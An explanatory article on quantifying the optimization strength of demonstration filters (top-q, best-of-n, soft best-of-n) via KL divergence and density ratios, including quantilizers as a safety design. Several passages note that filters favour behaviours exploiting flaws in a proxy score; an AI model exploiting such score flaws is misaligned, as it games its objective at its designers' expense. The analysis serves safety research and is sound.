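# How strongly demonstration filters optimize: KL divergence, bits and bounds on harm

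## What does it mean to measure how hard a filter optimizes?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recorded examples of someone doing it. These examples, called demonstrations, often come from people, who might steer a robot arm through a pick-and-place job, book a flight in a browser or write out the solution to a maths problem. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a neural network to predict what the demonstrator did next in a given situation. Developers of language models use the same method and call it supervised fine-tuning.

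A network trained by behavioural cloning copies clumsy demonstrations as faithfully as skilful ones. Practitioners therefore often score each demonstration, for example by whether the task succeeded, and train the network mostly or only on those that scored well. The demonstration distribution p is the probability distribution over behaviours from which the demonstrations come. A filtering rule keeps, drops or reweights demonstrations according to their score r, and the filtered distribution π is the result. The score is usually an imperfect proxy for what the designer wants.

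Three filtering rules are common. The top-q filter keeps the fraction q of demonstrations with the highest scores. Best-of-n draws n behaviours for the same task and keeps the one with the highest score. Exponential weighting keeps every demonstration and weights it in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is its score. A lower temperature β makes the selection stronger.

### Why practitioners filter

The name "percentile behaviour cloning" comes from *Decision Transformer* (2021), which cloned the top 10, 25, 40 or 100 per cent of a dataset, ranked by each episode's total reward. The paper used it as a diagnostic, because finding the best percentage required running each trained policy (the network's rule for choosing actions) in the environment. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Light, Liu and Hu, 2024) writes the filter as a weight inside the cloning loss, equal to 1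 if the episode's reward reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so dropping data is an extreme form of reweighting it.

The gains from filtering can be large. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) compared plain and filtered cloning. On simulated walking robots, keeping only the top 10 per cent of episodes raised the average normalized score from 39 to 78. On two simulated arm tasks, keeping only successful episodes raised the success rate from 45 to 89 per cent. Filtering helped most on mixed data, adding 55 points on walking data recorded over the course of a learner's training, compared with about 7 on walking data of middling quality. All these demonstrations came from trained programs. For the arm tasks, Omori and colleagues chose machine-made data partly because plain cloning already did well on the human recordings.

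Filtering can also hurt performance. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) reports that on a pick-and-place task with a physical robot, cloning the best half of the data scored 0.72 and cloning all of it scored 0.82, though each figure had an error range of about 0.2. A likely reason, given in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), is that filtering discards low-scoring episodes that may still hold useful information about the environment.

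Researchers still filter training data by outcome. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents to operate computers by fine-tuning them on trajectories that have passed verification, then using reinforcement learning. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a robot policy makes 20 attempts in each of 20 rounds, and after every round the researchers retrain it on all the successes so far. These attempts come from the policy rather than from people, but the same arithmetic applies with the policy's own distribution in place of p. *RynnValue* (2026) filters single frames of a demonstration, keeping a frame only if a learned measure of task progress shows a net gain over the window that follows.

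### Why filtering counts as optimization

Suppose demonstrators do a task in four ways, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score ranks C and D above the other two. A filter that keeps only C and D leaves a dataset that is two thirds C and one third D. Ordinary cloning on this dataset has the smallest loss when the network's probabilities match those of the data, so training moves the network's probabilities toward 0, 0, 0.67 and 0.33.

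Filtering the data before training changes the distribution that the network learns to copy, but no step of that training computes a reward or explicitly maximizes one. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, showing that once the failures are removed, the loss is the cross-entropy (the standard prediction loss) between the learner and a reward-weighted version of the data distribution.

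Reinforcement learning explicitly adjusts a policy to raise its expected reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) places filtered and weighted cloning under the heading "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) had already made the connection starting from reinforcement learning, in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. Qin and Springenberg (2025) applied it to fine-tuning large language models in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, building on results that go back to the 1990s.

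Their argument is short. Let m be the learner's distribution over behaviours, and let R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Reinforcement learning maximizes the learner's success rate J(m). Since the data come from p, rewrite that rate as an average over p:

J(m) = E_p[ (m/p) · R ]

Any positive number u satisfies u ≥ 1 + log u. With u = m/p, this gives

J(m) ≥ E_p[R] + E_p[ R · log(m/p) ]

The learner can change only one part of the right-hand side, E_p[R · log m], which is proportional to the average log-probability it gives to the successful demonstrations. Cloning the successes maximizes this average, and therefore maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective, provided that the learner puts no probability on behaviours that p never produces.

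This lower bound loosens as training proceeds. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trace the slack to the inequality itself, which is exact only at u = 1. In the example of the four behaviours, if C and D count as successes, the true success rate and the bound are both 0.3 before training, when m equals p. Once the learner matches the filtered data, its true success rate is 1, but the bound is only 0.3 × (1 + log(1/0.3)), or about 0.66.

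In that example the filter still reaches perfect success, because each behaviour either always works or never does. It falls short when success depends partly on chance. Qin and Springenberg describe two levers, where the left one succeeds half the time and the right one always succeeds. A demonstrator who pulls each equally often produces twice as many successes on the right as on the left, so a policy cloned from the successes pulls right two thirds of the time. Its average reward is 5/6, up from the demonstrator's 3/4, but always pulling right would earn 1. The filter discarded the failures, which were the evidence against the left lever. Qin and Springenberg propose giving more weight to kept data that the current policy already favours. This recovers the best policy here, but it leaves the learner using only one action, and in larger problems the weights can grow without limit unless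 the designer restricts them.

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to a question and rewards each relative to the group. Language-model training usually treats the text so far as the whole state and spreads one final reward evenly over every token. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that under these two assumptions GRPO reduces to repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples from the current model, except that the failures are kept and made less likely. Keeping the failures can matter a good deal. On a number puzzle called Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 71 per cent with GRPO, 66 with fine-tuning on successes and failures, and 54 with fine-tuning on successes alone. On grade-school maths, the three methods scored similarly.

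The match is closer for REINFORCE, a simpler method. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 0 or 1, with training samples that come from an improved version of the policy and an update that doesn't correct for this. It derives that, on any one problem, the REINFORCE update points in the same direction as fine-tuning on the successful samples. The two updates differ only in size, by a factor equal to the success rate.

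Filtered cloning seems to optimize less hard than reinforcement learning does. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) gave both methods the same prompts and the same answer checker, on a synthetic counting task with a 4-billion-parameter model. GRPO beat fine-tuning on successes by 8 to 11 percentage points. Even after a search over 27 training configurations, the fine-tuned model hardly improved on the original when each gave its single most likely answer. The successes in that run came from one round of sampling from the original model. Three rounds of fresh sampling from the updated model recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on one set of prompts. One task and one small model are thin evidence for the size of the gap, but its direction fits Le Roux and colleagues' argument that a learner trained only on successes stays close to the distribution that supplied them until someone draws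 new samples.

Filtered cloning pushes a learner towards higher reward, but a single pass does so only by a limited amount. The theory that connects filtered cloning to reinforcement learning doesn't quantify how much a particular filter pushes the learner. Measuring that requires comparing π with p directly.

### Density ratio, KL divergence, nats and bits

The density ratio w = π/p is the number of times more likely a behaviour is after filtering than before. For the filter that keeps C and D:

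| Behaviour | p | π | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.33 |

The largest density ratio is the maximum of the last column, 3.33. No behaviour becomes more likely by a greater factor than that. (Its logarithm has a name of its own, the max-divergence, or Rényi divergence of infinite order.)

The KL divergence is an average where the largest density ratio is a maximum. It is the mean of log w over behaviours drawn from π:

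KL(π‖p) = Σ π · log(π/p) = 0.67 × log 3.33 + 0.33 × log 3.33 ≈ 1.20

The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same filter comes to 1.74 bits. This means that each behaviour drawn from π gives an observer, on average, 1.74 bits of evidence that the behaviours come from π rather than p.

Researchers who study the side effects of optimization commonly use KL divergence to measure how strong the optimization is. An OpenAI post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people aim at it, uses the KL divergence from the original distribution to measure how much optimization has taken place. The two levers show why this is reasonable. Cloning the successes moves the policy from an even split to one third and two thirds, a shift of only 0.08 bits, while a policy that always pulls the right-hand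 lever is 1 bit away from the demonstrator.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and for filters the direction matters. The divergence from π to p stays finite in cases like this one, because a filter can only keep or reweight what demonstrators already did. The divergence from p to π averages log(p/π) over the original demonstrations, so behaviour A would contribute 0.4 × log(0.4/0), which is infinite. The same would happen with any filter that removes a behaviour entirely, so a rule that removed only a one-in-a-million behaviour would get the same infinite value as a rule that removed nearly everything.

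In the table, the KL divergence equals the logarithm of the largest density ratio because every surviving behaviour has the same w. This is true only of filters that either keep a behaviour or drop it. A gentler rule might halve the probability of A, triple that of D and leave B and C alone, making π 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Its KL divergence is 0.19 nats (0.28 bits), less than a sixth of the first filter's, but its largest density ratio is 3, nearly as high as the first filter's.

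Now suppose that D, despite its good score, is a harmful shortcut that finishes the job quickly but occasionally breaks something. Its base rate of harm, the probability ε that a demonstrator does it, is 0.1. The first filter raises that to 0.33 and the second to 0.30. The filters have very different KL divergences, but they make D almost equally likely. Even a shift of 0.28 bits can triple the probability of a harmful behavior.

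## What does keeping the top fraction cost?

The cost of a top-q filter takes two lines to derive. Let K be the set of behaviours that the filter keeps, which together have probability q under p. Filtering removes everything outside K and rescales the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The probability of a kept behaviour x therefore goes from p(x) to p(x)/q, and its density ratio is

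w(x) = π(x)/p(x) = 1/q

Every other behaviour has a density ratio of 0. Since π produces only kept behaviours, the KL divergence averages copies of the same number:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(x) · log(1/q) = log(1/q)

The filter that kept C and D in the earlier example had q = 0.3, and log(1/0.3) is the 1.20 nats found there. Some common settings come out as follows:

| Fraction kept (q) | KL in nats | KL in bits | Largest density ratio |
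|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 | 100 |

Each halving of the kept fraction adds one bit of KL divergence. The divergences from successive filters also add up. Keeping the top half of a dataset and then the top fifth of what remains gives a KL divergence of log 2 + log 5 = log 10, the same as keeping the top tenth in one step.

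The KL divergence of a top-q filter depends only on the fraction of demonstrations kept. Keeping the worst tenth gives the same KL divergence as keeping the best tenth, 2.30 nats, and so does keeping the best tenth according to a badly flawed score. The divergence measures how far the filter moves the distribution, but not whether the move is an improvement.

### Why the average equals the maximum

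A top-q filter gives every surviving behaviour the same density ratio, so its KL divergence equals the logarithm of its largest density ratio, as in the four-behaviour example. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves a more general result. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures indexed by a number called the order, and higher orders give more weight to large density ratios. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. The divergence never falls as the order rises. Leaving aside infinite values, it is the same at every order only if the new distribution is the old one conditioned on some event, which means keeping everything in one set and dropping everything else. Top-q filters do this, but best-of-n and exponential weighting generally don't, because they give surviving behaviours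 unequal ratios.

A top-q filter with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats makes no behaviour more than 10 times likelier. A rule with unequal ratios and the same divergence makes at least one behaviour more than 10 times likelier, and we can't tell how much more from the divergence alone.

### Pass/fail filters

Many scores record only success or failure. Keeping only the successes is a top-q filter with q equal to the success rate s, so the KL divergence is log(1/s). The OpenAI post on Goodhart's law gives the same formula for drawing samples until one lands in a chosen subset and keeping that one. Filtering recorded demonstrations therefore produces the same KL divergence as retrying until one passes.

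No other way of guaranteeing success costs less. Let m be any distribution that produces only successes. On every success π/p equals 1/s, so log(m/p) = log(m/π) + log(1/s). Averaging over m gives

KL(m‖p) = KL(m‖π) + log(1/s)

The first term on the right is zero only when m equals π. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) build a training method for language models on this property. Their target distribution removes a model's incorrect answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, which makes it the closest always-correct distribution to the original model. A model that gave the same correct proof every time would also always succeed, but it would be further from the original. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to drift towards such narrow policies.

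The designer chooses the test in a pass/fail filter, but how strongly it optimizes depends on how often demonstrators succeed at the task. If they succeed 90 per cent of the time, keeping only the successes gives a KL divergence of 0.15 bits from the original distribution and makes each success 1.11 times likelier. If they succeed 1 per cent of the time, the same test gives a divergence of 6.64 bits and makes each success 100 times likelier.

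A single figure for a mixed dataset can hide this difference. Suppose half the demonstrations come from the 90 per cent task and half from the 1 per cent task. The overall pass rate is 45.5 per cent, so the KL divergence for the whole dataset is 1.14 bits, and no pairing of task and behaviour becomes more than 2.2 times likelier. About 99 per cent of the surviving data come from the easy task. Within the hard task, however, each surviving behaviour is 100 times likelier than before filtering, and this is the distribution that a learner copies on that task. A top-q filter that ranks demonstrations of different tasks in one list has the same problem. The KL divergence should be calculated separately for each task.

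So far, the behaviour alone has determined whether a demonstration passes. When chance also plays a part, log(1/s) is the KL divergence from selecting behaviour and luck together, but a learner can copy only the behaviour. In the earlier example of two levers, three quarters of the pulls succeed, so the total divergence is log(4/3), or 0.42 bits. Only 0.08 bits of this comes from the change in how often each lever is pulled. The other 0.33 bits comes from selecting the left-hand pulls that happened to succeed.

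The gap can be far wider. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) considers a demonstrator who chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. Keeping only the successes raises the probability of choosing the better option from 0.5 to 0.505, a shift of about 0.00007 bits, even though discarding half the data looks like one bit of selection. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005.

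Russo also derives the effect of a pass/fail filter on a single decision, assuming later behaviour stays the same. The relative gain in the success rate equals the chi-squared divergence between the new and old action distributions, which is the variance of the density ratio under p. This equals the variance of the success rate across actions divided by the square of its mean, so the filter changes the policy very little when all actions have similar success rates. In the lever example, the density ratios are 2/3 and 4/3, which have a variance of 1/9, and the success rate rises by a ninth, from 3/4 to 5/6.

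Cloning the successes therefore exactly maximizes a first-order estimate of the improvement, subject to a limit on the chi-squared divergence. The data determine this limit, whereas in most methods of this type the designer sets it. A designer with a graded score can regain some control by choosing the threshold that counts as success. Russo shows that such thresholds can amplify the improvement, at the risk of optimizing something other than the true objective.

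### Ties at the threshold

A top-q filter sometimes has to split a group of demonstrations with equal scores, or a single common behaviour. Suppose in the four-behaviour example that D has the highest score and C the next highest, and that the designer wants to keep the top 20 per cent. D accounts for only 10 per cent, so the filter also keeps half of the C demonstrations. The filtered distribution is half D and half C, which makes D 5 times as likely as before and C 2.5 times as likely. The KL divergence is 1.26 nats, compared with log 5, or 1.61 nats, for a 20 per cent cut that doesn't split a group.

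With ties, log(1/q) is an upper limit on the KL divergence, and the filter reaches it only when it keeps all or none of the demonstrations of each behaviour. The divergence can be far below this limit when the score has few levels. If 90 per cent of demonstrations succeed and the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a filter that keeps the top 10 per cent has to choose among the successes. Choosing at random leaves the successes in their original proportions, so the KL divergence is log(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, instead of log(1/0.1), about 2.30 nats.

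The KL divergence also depends on how the software breaks ties. If it sorts tied demonstrations by length and keeps the shortest, length becomes a second score, and the divergence can rise back to 2.30 nats. A designer who reports only the percentage kept therefore hasn't given enough information to calculate the KL divergence.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the top-q filter as a design for safer AI in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes the result as a compromise between a human and an agent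 that maximizes expected utility. At q = 1 a quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-ranked action that the distribution ever produces.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) gives a version that is easy to build, which ranks human demonstrations by a proxy reward and trains a network to imitate the top fraction. Carey tested it in three simulated games. The procedure is percentile behaviour cloning, but Carey used it to limit how far a learner could exploit flaws in the proxy.

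Both versions rest on a lemma, which says that a q-quantilizer never takes any action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does:

π(a) ≤ p(a)/q

The two sides are equal for actions above the threshold, and the left side is 0 for actions below it. Only an action at the threshold needs an argument. Carey's definition gives it the probability left over after the higher-ranked actions get theirs. The threshold action and everything above it have a total probability of at least q under p, so giving each of them p(a)/q would bring the total to at least 1. The leftover is therefore at most the threshold action's p(a)/q. So the lemma still holds when there are ties, although the formula for the KL divergence does not.

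Summing the inequality over a set of actions gives the same limit for any event. If demonstrators cause some harm with probability ε, its probability under the filtered distribution is at most ε/q. The factor 1/q also limits expected harm. MIRI notes that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution.

A top-q filter also gets the highest expected score possible when no behaviour may become more than 1/q times likelier. Under this limit, a behaviour x with original probability p(x) can have a new probability of at most p(x)/q, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. The designer maximizes the expected score by giving the highest-scoring behaviour as much probability as the limit allows, then the next highest, until the total reaches 1. This produces exactly the top-q filter.

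To prove it, let t be the score at the threshold, π the top-q filter and m any other distribution that respects the limit. Both distributions sum to 1, so subtracting t from every score doesn't change the difference between their averages:

E_π[r] − E_m[r] = Σ (π(x) − m(x)) · (r(x) − t)

Where the score is above t, π is at its upper limit, so both brackets are at least zero. Where the score is below t, π is zero, so neither bracket is positive. Where the score equals t, the second bracket is zero. Therefore no term in the sum is negative, so m cannot have the higher average.

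If A, B, C and D have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, keeping the top 30 per cent gives an average score of 2.33. Always choosing D would give 3, but would make D 10 times likelier than before filtering, instead of 3.33 times. The proof covers only the score. If the highest-scoring behaviours exploit a flaw in the score, the filter keeps those behaviours first.

### Few bits for many samples

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so each further bit of selection takes twice as many samples. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers building a quantilizer from a generative model, such as a language model trained on human text. The obvious method is to draw about 1/q samples and return the best one. Ten samples give roughly 3.3 bits of selection, a thousand give 10 and a million give 20. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing is probably uncompetitive with using a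 bigger model and training it for longer. He also doubts that it would be worth having even if it took no more compute, because whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful than its base model also makes it more dangerous.

A commenter on the post replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that are not generative models. On this view, quantilizers are useful where the training distribution really is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The commenter accepted that the performance penalty matters, but suggested training a student model on the filtered data.

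Filtered cloning, which trains a student on the selected samples, greatly reduces the sampling required. Someone who wants top-1-per-cent behaviour on a million occasions would need 100 million samples if they drew 100 each time. Collecting 10,000 selected samples to train a student takes a million draws, and this is done only once. But each extra bit of selection still doubles the number of recordings needed for each one kept, which soon becomes impractical when people have to make them. A dataset of 1,000 human demonstrations at q = 0.01 requires 100,000 recordings.

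The commenter thought the trade-off between safety and filtering mattered less than whether the training distribution was safe in the first place. The lemma partly supports this view. If demonstrators cause a harm once in a million attempts, keeping the top 1 per cent can raise the rate to at most one in 10,000, but if they cause it once in a hundred, every attempt kept could cause it.

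## What does picking the best of n cost?

Keeping only the highest-scoring of ten demonstrations of each task discards 90 per cent of the data, as a top-10-per-cent filter does. But the KL divergence is smaller, because the best of ten isn't always in the top 10 per cent of what demonstrators do.

We can calculate the difference from ranks alone. Let u be a behaviour's quantile, the probability that a fresh draw from p scores no higher than it. The median behaviour has u = 0.5 and the best has u = 1. Suppose for now that behaviours vary continuously, so no single one has positive probability, and that no two share a score. Then a random demonstration's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

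The winner's quantile is below u only if all n candidates fall below u, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile. The quantile had a density of 1 under p, so this is also the density ratio:

w(u) = n · u^(n−1)

The ratio is largest at u = 1, where it equals n. The KL divergence is the average of log w over winners, and log u averages −1/n over winners, so

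KL(π‖p) = log n + (n − 1) · E_π[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL in nats | KL in bits | Largest density ratio | KL of a top-1/n filter, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.02 | 10 | 2.30 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 64 | 4.16 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 14.43 | 60,000 | 11.00 |

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n is almost exactly one nat lower than that of the top-1/n filter. All n candidates miss the top 1/n with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent for large n and 35 per cent for n = 10, and the winner then comes from further down. Even within the top tenth, best-of-10 doesn't make every behaviour 10 times likelier, as the top-tenth filter does. At the 90th percentile, the factor is only 3.9.

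Best-of-n increases the probability of some behaviours by a larger factor than others, and its KL divergence understates the largest factor. Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.40 nats and makes the very best behaviours 10 times likelier. A top-q filter with the same divergence keeps about a quarter of the data and makes no behaviour more than 4.1 times likelier. For large n, the largest factor under best-of-n is e (about 2.7) times the largest under a top-q filter with the same divergence.

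*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives formulas for other divergences. The Rényi divergence of best-of-10 rises from 1.40 nats at order 1 to 1.66 at order 2 and 2.30 at infinite order, whereas that of a top-tenth filter is 2.30 at every order. The chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 4.3 for best-of-10, compared with 9 for the top-tenth filter.

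### From exact answer to upper bound

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues made early use of the formula in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They sampled up to 512 summaries of a post from a language model and kept the one that scored highest under a reward model, a network trained to predict which summaries people prefer. Their appendix gives KL divergences "computed analytically" from the formula, ranging from 1.2 nats for n = 8 to 5.2 nats for n = 512. The policies they trained by reinforcement learning had KL divergences between 1.8 and 19 nats. Best-of-n would need about 485 million samples per summary to reach 19 nats.

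Hilton and Gao's 2022 OpenAI post on Goodhart's law gives log n as the naive guess and log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact answer. The table's figure of 60,000 comes from the same post. In OpenAI's summarization work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n needs roughly 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats.

The post stated the formula for distributions with no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a probability above zero. Language models don't meet this condition, because they build outputs of limited length from a finite vocabulary, and every output they can produce has a positive probability. Other papers still applied the formula to language models as an equality.

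Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. A behaviour with positive probability occupies a stretch of quantiles rather than a point. If the stretch runs from a to b, its length b − a is the behaviour's probability under p, and best-of-n picks the behaviour whenever the winning quantile lands there:

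π(x) = bⁿ − aⁿ

The density ratio of x is therefore the average of n·u^(n−1) over its stretch. Because w log w is convex, this averaging can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.

In the running example of four behaviours, with D scoring highest and A lowest, D occupies the quantiles from 0.9 to 1. Best-of-10 picks D with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65, which makes it 6.5 times as likely as before, rather than 10 times. The KL divergence is 1.30 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. The gap is wider for best-of-64, where the true divergence is 2.29 nats and the formula gives 3.17. No value of n can raise the true divergence above log 10, or 2.30 nats, which is the divergence when D is always picked.

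Mroueh proved the same bound in a different way that also covers tied scores. The proof starts with n exponentially distributed random numbers, whose maximum has exactly the KL divergence in the formula. It then converts these numbers into scores and the scores into behaviours. This conversion can merge distinct cases but never split identical ones, so it cannot increase the divergence. The divergence stays the same if every behaviour has its own score and the scores vary continuously without gaps. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) adopts the correction and uses the formula as an inequality.

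### How wrong the formula can be

Beirami and colleagues' simplest example has two equally likely outcomes, scored 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse outcome only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The better outcome's probability can at most double, from 1/2 to 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence is already 0.685 nats at n = 10, where the formula gives 1.40. At n = 60,000 the formula gives 10 nats, although the distribution has barely changed since n = 10.

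The formula is accurate when the candidates are unlikely to include the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million, the error is at most 0.008 nats for best-of-64. For best-of-1,000, the error could be as large as 2 nats under this bound, and the formula gives 5.9 nats. A sharper bound replaces δ with the probability that two independent draws give the same output. It equals four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n candidates.

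At the other extreme, once n is large enough for the top-scoring output to appear many times, the formula's error grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues found this with a real language model, Gemma 9B, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", to which its answers vary little. The formula was already loose at n of about 20.

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the winner's probability under the original model. It treats the winner as the highest-scoring possible output, so that it wins whenever at least one copy appears among the n candidates, and treats everything below it as continuous. The estimate is the KL divergence of this simplified distribution, which the user averages over several runs. In the two-outcome example with n = 10, it gives 0.687 nats against a true value of 0.685. The estimate never exceeds the old formula. They conjecture that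 on average it never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials support this, but it has not yet been proved. A single run can be far off when a rare, high-scoring output appears among the candidates in only some runs.

The correction does not lower the largest density ratio, which can stay close to n when the best output is rare, even if the KL divergence is far below the formula's value. Another of their examples has five outputs, where the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100 the true KL divergence is 1.41 nats, while the formula gives 3.62. But the filter picks the best output whenever it appears among the 100 draws, which makes that output 99.5 times as likely as it is in a single draw.

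### Best-of-n on demonstrations

The formula's accuracy depends on how finely the behaviours and scores vary. Robot trajectories recorded as joint angles almost never repeat, so the formula is accurate for them if the score is also finely graded. But people filling in a web form may produce only three or four distinct click sequences. If the best sequence makes up a fifth of the demonstrations, the KL divergence can't exceed log 5, or 1.61 nats, however large n is.

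Pass/fail scores cause the same saturation even when every trajectory is unique, so it isn't enough for the behaviours to be continuous. Let s be the success rate, and suppose that ties are settled at random. Best-of-n returns a failure only if all n attempts fail, so its success rate is S = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Successes keep their original proportions among themselves, and so do failures, which leaves a two-outcome divergence:

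KL(π‖p) = S · log(S/s) + (1 − S) · log((1 − S)/(1 − s))

As n grows, S approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log(1/s), the same as for keeping every success and dropping every failure.

| n | Formula | s = 50% | s = 10% | s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 2.29 | 1.50 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 |

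On the hardest task, best-of-10 has a KL divergence of only 0.13 nats, because nine batches in ten contain no success and the filter then returns a random failure. Even so, it makes each success 9.6 times as likely.

Anyone building a training set would probably discard the batches in which every attempt failed. Best-of-n then becomes an ordinary pass/fail filter on each task, with a KL divergence of log(1/s) for every n. But n still affects which tasks enter the dataset. A task with a 1 per cent success rate yields at least one success in 10 per cent of batches of ten and 47 per cent of batches of 64, so a larger n brings in more of the low-success tasks, which require the largest change in the learner.

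*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much a language model must change when it learns from its own solutions to maths problems. If the original model solves a problem once in N attempts, a model trained to solve it with probability η must have a KL divergence from the original of at least about η · log N − H(η) nats, where H(η) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability η. For N = 16 and η = 0.9, this is 2.2 nats. The hard problems also had the least reliable scores. When human experts rechecked solutions that an automatic checker had passed, they rejected 28 per cent on problems that had taken two attempts to produce both a pass and a fail, and 49 per cent on problems that had taken five to eight.

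The KL divergence is difficult to estimate in practice for human demonstrations because Beirami and colleagues' estimator uses the winner's probability under p. A language model can calculate this probability for its own outputs, but nobody knows it for a person's behaviour. A cloned network could supply an approximate value, which would include the network's errors.

For demonstrators who repeat a task until they succeed, the same paper offers a simpler estimate. If the first success comes on attempt M, the sum

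1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1)

equals log(1/s) on average, without anyone having to know s. A success on the first attempt counts as 0 nats, and one on the fifth attempt as 2.08. Averaging over tasks gives the mean divergence per task, which avoids the distortion that comes from pooling easy and hard tasks. For the earlier mixture of a 90 per cent task and a 1 per cent task, this average is 3.40 bits when both tasks count equally, compared with 1.14 bits for the pooled data. The estimate does assume that attempts are independent, and people usually improve with practice.

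### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n has one setting, a whole number, and always takes the top candidate however small its lead. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, introduced a gentler version with a temperature. It draws n candidates from p as before, then picks one of them at random, choosing candidate i with probability

λ_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

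Suppose four candidates have scores of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and β is 0.5. Their chances of selection are 8, 12, 22 and 59 per cent. As β falls towards zero, the top candidate's chance approaches 100 per cent, which is standard best-of-n. As β grows, the choice approaches uniform, and the filter's output approaches an ordinary sample from p.

If β stays fixed while n grows, soft best-of-n approaches exponential weighting of the whole distribution. Verdun and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n and, for scores between 0 and 1, is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. At β = 0.5 and n = 64, this bound is 0.02 nats, so 64 candidates are plenty. At β = 0.1, getting the bound down to 0.01 nats would take about 550,000 candidates, because small batches rarely contain the high scorers that strong weighting depends on.

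How far soft best-of-n moves from p is a separate matter. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved that with scores between 0 and 1

KL(π‖p) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−1/β)) )

The reason for softening is that always taking the top candidate can exploit errors in the score. The expression inside the logarithm also limits the density ratio, which is how many times likelier selection makes a behaviour. This ratio is n times the behaviour's average chance of selection when it is one of the candidates. That chance is highest if the behaviour scores 1 and the other n − 1 candidates all score 0, and substituting these scores gives the expression. With β = 0.5, soft best-of-10 therefore makes no behaviour more than 4.5 times likelier, compared with 10 times for ordinary best-of-10. As n grows, the limit rises only towards exp(1/β), which is about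 7.4 for this β.

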